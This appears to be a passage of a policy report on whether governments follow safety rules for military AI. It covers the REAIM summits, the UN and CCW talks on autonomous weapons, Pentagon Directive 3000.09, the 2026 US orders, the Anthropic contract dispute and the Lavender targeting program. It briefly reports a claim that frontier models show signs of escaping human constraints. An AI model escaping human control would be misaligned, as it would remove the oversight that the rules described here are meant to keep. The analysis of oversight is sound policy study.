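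Five cases cannot rule out other explanations. The FBI may have improved mainly because the rules became easy to follow once the software excluded the data by default. The reforms of the 1970s also followed Vietnam and Watergate, when Congress was unusually willing to confront a president.

These cases, too, are famous because somebody exposed them, so they suffer from the same selection effect as lists of broken treaties. Some abuses will never come out. In 1973 the director of the CIA ordered the destruction of its files on MKULTRA, a programme that had given LSD to people without their knowledge. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted in 1995 that many records of the radiation experiments had been lost or destroyed. GAO (2026), the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the FBI's rules for "assessments", which are inquiries the FBI can open without evidence of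 a crime. The FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of those rules, and acknowledges that this probably undercounts the breaches.

Cases in which governments quietly followed their own rules are missing too. In Project Whitecoat, which ran from 1954 to 1973, the Army infected volunteers with diseases such as Q fever to test vaccines and treatments. About 2,300 soldiers took part, nearly all of them Seventh-day Adventists who refused to carry weapons. Researchers explained the experiments, the men signed consent forms, and many declined particular studies. Critics have asked how free the choice was for a conscript who might otherwise go to Vietnam as a medic. Even so, the Army seems to have largely followed Wilson's rule in this project, which is much less well known than the experiments in which other Army researchers secretly gave soldiers LSD during the same years.

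## What states have agreed and refused on military AI

Governments have had several chances to accept safety rules for military AI, and their responses are more direct evidence than an analogy with gas or landmines. They have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. Dozens have endorsed voluntary principles, but treaty negotiations have not begun.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

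In February 2023 the US State Department published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which it revised that November. States that endorse it agree that their armed forces should take ten measures. For example, lawyers should review military AI for compliance with the law of war, and senior officials should oversee its most consequential uses, including weapons. People who use or approve a system should be trained to understand its limits and not to trust it too readily. Engineers should test each system throughout its life, and commanders should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

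By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia. Officials from the endorsing states met near Washington in March 2024 and set up working groups on testing, accountability and oversight.

The declaration does not ban any weapons or provide for inspections. Most of its measures are shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because a competent army would want to test its systems and be able to turn them off anyway. They also resemble rules the Pentagon had already written for itself, so the United States gave up little by proposing them. The February version also had a measure to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left it out. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, and three of them (the United States, Britain and France) had already promised this in 2022.

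### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which produced a voluntary text. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the support for these texts.

| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
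| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 40 by late February | No | No |

The figure of 35 comes from a Reuters report by Waldersee (2026), *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. According to that report, China joined neither of the earlier texts, but Reuters counted China among the signatories in its 2023 coverage.

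The 2026 text contains 20 principles. States that signed it affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

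Delegates told Waldersee that some governments hesitated because relations between the United States and its European allies had become tense and their future was uncertain. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of earlier years, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

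His explanation is a little odd for a text that nobody can enforce. In the two-state game, a government that feared its rival could sign the rule and then ignore it. If signing had no consequences, fifty states would have had little reason to decline. Perhaps officials expected allies, courts or their own lawyers to hold them to the text, in which case even a voluntary rule has some force. But the delegates' account of transatlantic tension suggests that some refusals had more to do with who else was signing than with the principles.

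RSIS rejects another explanation, that states had moved their attention to the UN General Assembly, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI. This shows that both countries saw the summits and the UN process as complementary. Other governments might still have seen less need to sign a summit text when the UN was discussing the same subject and had scheduled a three-day exchange on it in Geneva for June 2026. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, many participants thought REAIM had reached "an inflection point".

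The 2026 text also left out some of the stronger proposals. A commission set up through the summits had made five main recommendations in September 2025. The text took up two of them, on ethical and legal principles and on national policies for human responsibility. It omitted the other three, which were a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a network of experts. RSIS attributes the last two omissions to the cost of new institutions.

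### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions, but they are not binding. In December 2023 it passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. A year later 166 states voted for a resolution to hold further consultations in New York, and three, including Russia, voted against.

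The United States supported both resolutions. In 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a third, which urged the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their preparatory work with a view to negotiations. That resolution also passed by a very large majority.

Votes like these show that most governments want to discuss the subject. They are weaker evidence that those governments would accept limits, because voting for consultations does not commit a state to anything.

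### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A binding rule would have the best chance of including the main military powers if it were negotiated in the CCW. But a single government can also most easily prevent a rule there, because the CCW decides by consensus and any party can in practice block a decision by objecting. Since banning blinding lasers in 1995, the parties have tightened their rules on mines and agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but they have not banned another kind of weapon.

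In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts until 2026 to work out the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft by September, before the deadline.

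The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for a review conference, which they hold about every five years. States that wanted a treaty hoped the conference would authorise negotiations. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to observers speaking, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other parties continued informally to get around its veto, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting.

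The Stop Killer Robots campaign published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more carefully as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but news agencies also put support at around 100.

The wording changed a good deal over the next two days. Magnus Løvold, who works for an organisation that wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of the successive drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

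| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with the choice left open |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
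| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

Russia reportedly objected at two in the morning to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three. Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

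The consensus rule explains why nearly all the concessions came from the majority. If the conference had ended without a decision, the experts' mandate would have run out. That was acceptable to Russia, which did not want a treaty, but the states that wanted one would have lost even the talks. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they feared leaving with nothing. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as having said publicly that Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

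The change of verb probably matters less than the reports suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" was the greater loss, because a protocol to the CCW is binding, whereas an instrument could be anything from a treaty to a list of good practices.

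### Whether the mandate is progress

Under the decision, government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the experts would have to work out which weapons the law of war already prohibits and which states could regulate instead (Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The Swiss also pointed out that an immediate treaty mandate was not achievable under the consensus rule.

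The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. It had asked for such rules within a year. In August its president and the UN Secretary-General had repeated a joint appeal, first made in 2023, for states to agree on rules by 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

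Both judgements are fair. The previous mandate called for the elements of an instrument and the new one calls for an instrument, so the talks have advanced slightly. But the experts work by consensus, as will the conference that receives their draft, so Russia or the United States could refuse a binding text in 2028 for the same reasons as in 2026. The experts' recommendation would put more pressure on the two countries only if it came with a draft they had helped to write.

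### What each side wants

The United States argued for voluntary norms. According to Stanciuc, it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines on the first day. It also told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that same week, but it remained reluctant to accept a treaty. Løvold holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible for the outcome. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a different view from diplomats who spoke to the Guardian. They accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

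Russia says the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, so new rules are unnecessary. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and must stay within a forum that decides by consensus. Its claim about existing law has some merit, since armies must already review new weapons and may not aim at civilians. But existing law does not settle how much control a person must keep over an attack, which the pro-treaty states want to decide.

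Those states argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, not automated targeting. Among them, Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand pressed hardest for a binding protocol and wanted to finish it within a year. A Brazilian delegate told the conference that such weapons were "not weapons of the future", because armies were already using them. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on earlier treaties, said states could negotiate a new one in 15 months.

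China was more open to a treaty than either the United States or Russia. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian, it expressed support for a new protocol or at least willingness to consider one. But since 2018 China has defined the weapons it would ban very narrowly. They must be lethal, act without any human involvement from start to finish, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon. A ban on these terms would restrict armies even less than the ban on blinding lasers, and China could support it without giving up anything its army plans to use. China could also sound willing at little risk as long as it expected Russia or the United States to object.

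Several American allies stood in between. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that France and Germany were among the states that favoured a non-binding agreement. The reports may differ only because each outlet classified a compromise differently.

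Support shrank as the proposed commitment grew. In 2024, 166 states voted for consultations. Ninety-eight supported or were open to a binding instrument, and about a dozen backed the one-year deadline. These figures come from different bodies with different members, so the comparison is rough. The opponents included several of the states with the most advanced weapons. Downs and colleagues would predict this, because the states with the most to give up have the strongest reason to refuse a rule that would require them to change a lot.

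Pro-treaty states could now negotiate outside the CCW, as Løvold urges and as they have done before. In 2006 CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway started separate talks, and the states that joined them finished a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be strict and finished quickly, but at first it would bind mainly states that were willing to restrain themselves anyway. Supporters hope it would make the weapons less acceptable even to governments that never signed, much as the United States followed most of the landmine treaty for decades without joining it.

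### The United States and China

The two largest military powers, the United States and China, have agreed on one narrow rule, that the decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this at a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, the first time the two leaders had done so together. The statement was voluntary and included no means of verification, but each leader had selfish reasons to honor it.

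Nuclear-armed states have been much less willing to let others put the rule in writing. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. RSIS attributes both this and the lack of a nuclear clause in the latest REAIM text to their dislike of any conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. If that is right, a government can sincerely intend to keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons and still refuse any obligation to others to do so.

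The next steps after the 2024 statement came in the autumn of 2026. In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they met again in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026).

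The Shenzhen agreement could be much broader than the nuclear one, depending on what it means. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent telling CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing even a single target alone, while the second probably would not, because one drone strike is hardly a major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

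Bessent made his announcement on the same Friday that the American delegation in Geneva was resisting a binding rule on human control. The two positions are compatible because a general understanding between two presidents leaves each free to decide what it requires, while a protocol would let other states argue that an army had broken it. The timing suggests that the US government objected more to a legal duty than to the principle.

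### What a signature says about conduct in war

RSIS treats endorsements of the REAIM texts as a barometer of support for limits on military AI. They work fairly well for this purpose, since a signature shows what a government is willing to support in public when it signs, but they are much less useful for predicting what an army will do.

A government that refuses to sign may still show restraint. It may even refuse because it expects its own courts and lawyers to enforce the rule strictly. The United States did not endorse the 2026 REAIM text, but that did not cancel the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. A government can also sign and leave its army free to do nearly everything it did before. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 principles during a war in which campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons. Such testing or use need not breach the principles, because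 they affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons without banning any of them.

Morrow found that ratification was associated with better compliance only among democracies, which is another reason for caution. The treaties he studied were binding and often had detailed rules, so a voluntary text with 20 general principles should have less effect. Enemies in his data also tended to behave alike, so a state's conduct with autonomous weapons may depend more on its opponent than on the agreements it has signed.

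The commitments governments accept most readily also leave out the details that would matter most in a war. The Guardian's account of the Geneva talks cites reports by investigative journalists that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If one officer had to approve them all, each decision would get 3.6 seconds. With a hundred officers, each decision would get six minutes, which might be enough to check a building against a map but not to find out who was inside. In either case a human would be involved in every decision, so both armies could keep the promise Bessent described while their officers did little more than confirm the software's choices.

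## The rules governments set for their own use of AI

A defence ministry that writes a rule for its own forces needs no other country's consent, whereas in Geneva, Russia could hold up a rule on autonomous weapons by objecting to a verb. A ministry's rules can therefore be stricter than a treaty and be adopted sooner. The ministry can also rewrite them at any time. In 2026, for example, the US president ordered the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

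### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify a level. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of war and even between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a weapon may have exercised enough judgement, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

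The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lists what they have to check. For example, the design must account for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the Pentagon later changes the algorithms or the intended targets substantially, the weapon needs a new review.

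An army could accept these rules without giving up much, because they don't require a weapon to be as safe as possible. The drafters defined minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and added that it doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

The waiver for urgent military need lifts the senior review, but not the separate requirements for testing and human judgement. However, the directive doesn't define urgent need, and its paragraph on waivers sets no expiry date. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among several significant loopholes that the Pentagon had carried over from the 2012 version.

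Outsiders have little way to know how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. Its officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and that statement is still one of the few public facts about how the rule works in practice.

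Congress has responded by demanding information. A law for the 2024 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and give its reasons. A law passed a year later requires annual reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons, and another, for 2026, requires notice of every waiver. These laws don't restrict any weapon, but they inform committees that can refuse to fund one. Nobody outside the Pentagon could do as much about Wilson's secret memorandum on human experiments.

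### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a new AI strategy for the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The strategy treats military AI as a race (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth told his staff that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

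Under the strategy, staff must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where he wanted "blockers" eliminated. He also ordered officials to measure how quickly they deployed AI, how much people used it and how much it helped their missions, but didn't ask for a count of malfunctions or accidents.

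The strategy doesn't mention Directive 3000.09, so it left the senior review formally in place. But the directive isn't a statute, and a broad reading of Hegseth's order would let a board run by an under secretary waive a review that only the Deputy Secretary could waive before. It is unclear whether Congress would be told of such a waiver, since the notification law covers waivers issued under the directive. There is no public sign that the board has waived a weapons review, and Pentagon lawyers might well object if it tried.

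Hegseth did drop one kind of safeguard outright, the restrictions that suppliers placed on lawful military uses of their AI. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

### The president's order of June 2026

President Trump extended this policy to the intelligence agencies on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to speed up their adoption of AI and remove unnecessary barriers. It keeps several safeguards, stated in general terms. Agencies must test their AI systems and be able to monitor and correct them, and commanders remain accountable for how their staff use the systems.

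The order also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but this adds little protection because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the order "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. A standard clause at the end also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court.

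Trump rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its guidance. Biden's officials had banned national security agencies from some uses of AI, such as removing people from the president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The new order lists no banned uses, and its published text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, although it provides for a classified annex. It gives officials 90 days to write a replacement policy on how agencies should govern their AI. The American position on nuclear launch may be unchanged, but the published order doesn't commit the agencies to it.

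The Pentagon had the same 90 days, until about 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and had to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. Regular reviews could keep it useful as the technology changes, and Tan argues that its definitions need only an update. But each review is also an opportunity to loosen the directive, and the main purpose of the order requiring the reviews is speed.

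Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the short deadline mainly on grounds of military self-interest. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes his letter to Hegseth, in which he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and to civilian deaths in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

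The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the date or issued a text that only Congress has seen. The 2023 version is still the latest public one.

### A Senate draft and a new command

Some senators wanted Congress to control the rule instead of the Pentagon. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would turn the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, let operators intervene, and include fail-safes for switching to manual control. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear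 weapon.

The text came largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. This is some evidence that a legislature will support binding safety rules for its own army, even during a race. The text would also prevent Hegseth's board from waiving the review, since the board cannot waive a statute. However, the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it seems to have regarded the safeguards as compatible with rapid expansion. The text would also rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon had asked to cut that office's budget by two thirds, and the rule would do little good if the office could not afford the tests.

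In September Hegseth proposed a much larger institution for using autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command will both buy and operate drones under a four-star officer, and that the Pentagon wants it running by 1 October 2027. Each branch of the armed forces is also creating specialist careers for what Hegseth called "a new generation of autonomous warfighters".

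The reports of his announcement don't mention any safeguard that the command would add or remove. The command would have to follow Directive 3000.09, which covers the whole department. The greater risk to the directive is indirect. Legro found that armed services press their governments to use the weapons they have trained and organised themselves around. By that reasoning, a command whose officers owe their careers to autonomous weapons will become a powerful opponent of any rule that limits those weapons. But the command could also come to know the weapons' faults better than anyone else in the army, and a commander who has seen a drone attack the wrong vehicle may want stricter tests.

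Creating the Autonomous Warfare Command requires legislation, which gives Congress a chance to attach conditions. The Senate committee's draft already includes a similar command alongside its safeguards. But if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Pentagon could then start much of the work without accepting any conditions.

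### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to open conflict with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed the safeguards. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger the security of military systems.

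Trump's June order turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* explains that a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it thought the armed forces were using it unsafely. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

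The government had made the designation under two laws, and the courts split over it. In August a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

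The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because a government can have a real reason to worry about depending on a supplier and still punish that supplier for what it says. Neither ruling settles how much control a person should have over a weapon.

The Pentagon argues that the law and elected officials should decide what the armed forces may do. Voters can remove a president and Congress can pass a law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A company that can veto one use of its model could veto others, perhaps in the middle of a war, and a different company might impose limits for much worse reasons. The order links public trust in the armed forces to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts with the democratic process.

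Critics can accept all of this and reply that the law leaves gaps in the two areas Anthropic named. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wrote the main policy on them and can rewrite it. As for surveillance, American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Advisers to the Director of National Intelligence warned in a report declassified in 2023 that such data can reveal intimate details about people's lives. An agency learns a little from one person's records, but an AI system could combine records on millions of people, and a contract limited to lawful uses would not prevent this.

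The gaps are mainly a reason for Congress to pass better laws. Until it does, a supplier's refusal is one of the few outside checks on the government. It is a weak check because a company protects its own interests as well as the public's, its terms cover only its own models, and the Pentagon can buy from its competitors.

The government's intentions are harder to infer from its refusal. It may want to use AI in ways that Anthropic would have forbidden, or it may have no such plans and simply not want an obligation to a contractor. Similarly, nuclear-armed states that intend to keep people in charge of their weapons refuse to promise others that they will. The order strengthens rules that keep outsiders from interfering with military AI, as the locks on nuclear weapons did, and removes a rule that would have limited the leaders themselves.

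### Exemptions for armies and intelligence agencies

Other governments avoid this conflict by leaving the armed forces out of their AI laws from the start.

| Rule | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies and public authorities, including the police | AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Public authorities and companies acting for them, with some flexibility over other companies | National defence entirely, and national security if a state chooses |
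| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Organisations that use AI without offering it to the public |
| US budget office memo M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies' own use of AI | National security systems |

The European Union gives two reasons for its exemption. Its treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and its lawmakers considered international law a more suitable framework for military AI. The second reason would be more convincing if states had agreed on such a framework, but after more than a decade of talks under the CCW, they have only agreed to keep drafting one.

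The European exemption depends on how a government uses a system, not on who built it. If the police later use an army's surveillance software for ordinary crime, the AI Act applies to it. This limits the loophole, but it also gives a government a reason to describe a borderline use as national security.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, included a slightly narrower exemption for national security in its AI convention. A state that uses the exemption must still follow international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. These requirements don't apply to national defence, which is outside the convention's scope.

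China plans to go further in regulating civilian AI. *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, on the news site ifeng (2026), reports that the economic planning agency said on 3 November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. In the same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. A government that believes this has its own reason to adopt safety rules, including for its army.

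The planned standards may not apply to the army. China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to rules written by the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. If the AI standards follow that pattern, the Chinese army will write its own rules, as the Pentagon does, and will probably publish less of them than the Pentagon does.

An army exempt from an AI law must still follow the law of war, and the Pentagon's directive goes further than many civilian laws in some respects. But the exemptions remove the regulators and courts that might otherwise check the uses of AI most likely to kill people.

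### Whether civilian agencies follow their own AI rules

Audits of civilian agencies give some idea of how governments behave when a rule on AI is fairly easy to follow and no enemy is involved. A 2020 executive order required American agencies to list their uses of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, reviewed the lists of 23 civilian agencies. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Only 5 of the 20 lists were comprehensive, and the rest had gaps or errors.

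Some mistakes overstated the use of AI rather than concealing it. GAO found in 2024 that the Department of Homeland Security had listed two uses of AI in cybersecurity, one of which wasn't AI. When GAO compared the other with 11 practices from its own guidance on accountable AI, it found that the department had fully followed four, partly followed five and not followed two. One of the two it hadn't followed was checking whether the data were reliable.

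Errors like these look more like neglect than defiance, which fits Chayes and Chayes's view that governments often fall short without deciding to cheat. The FBI's record on facial recognition is harder to excuse. GAO reported in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) that FBI officials had told colleagues that certain staff must complete training before using one such service. In practice the FBI only recommended the training, and 10 of the 196 people who had used the service had completed it.

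The British government had similar trouble with its register of algorithms. It made entries compulsory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to *Use of AI in Government* (House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, 2025).

American rules have since become more demanding. In 2024 Biden's budget office issued a memo requiring agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Trump's budget office replaced that memo in April 2025 with M-25-21, which keeps minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI and gave agencies another year to comply. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive the safeguards. The main structure survived a change of president, which supports those who expect governments to keep safety rules.

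Listing software in a spreadsheet takes an agency a few days. If three quarters of the lists were faulty, we shouldn't assume that agencies follow rules that require much more work. But the audits measure paperwork, and a department with a poor list may still run its systems carefully.

### Twenty seconds for each target

Outsiders can seldom compare a rule on AI with what soldiers do in war. Israel's war in Gaza is an exception, because intelligence officers described their work to a journalist and the army replied. Abraham (2024) interviewed six of the officers for *'Lavender'*, an investigation in +972 Magazine. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war.

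Under the army's stated rule, an analyst must examine each target independently and verify that it is a lawful target under international law and the army's own directives. But according to the officers, the army approved wide use of the program's lists about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were correct. They said officers didn't have to examine the intelligence behind the program's choices, and one said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

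Checking all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or roughly one working week for five people. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the people on the list were not militants. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, so this isn't an estimate of deaths. Checking the person's sex could have caught few of the program's mistakes, since most of the people it wrongly marked were presumably men too.

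The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the analysts who use it must carry out independent examinations. It didn't say in its reply how long those examinations took.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because the witnesses are anonymous and the army hasn't released its records. Six officers described the same system, which is substantial evidence, but other units may have had different experiences. The two accounts are also partly compatible, because an army can order analysts to examine every target and still give them so many names that they barely examine each one.

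The Israeli army also changed some rules openly within its own ranks. The New York Times's *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) describes an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on a militant. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, but said its forces had kept to the law. An officer who followed the new order would have complied with the army's rules, so counting breaches would not reveal the change.

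Directive 3000.09 would probably not have covered a system like Lavender either. The officers said that the software recommended people and a human approved each strike, so no weapon selected its own target. The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Targeting software would then need the same kind of senior review as a drone that fires by itself.
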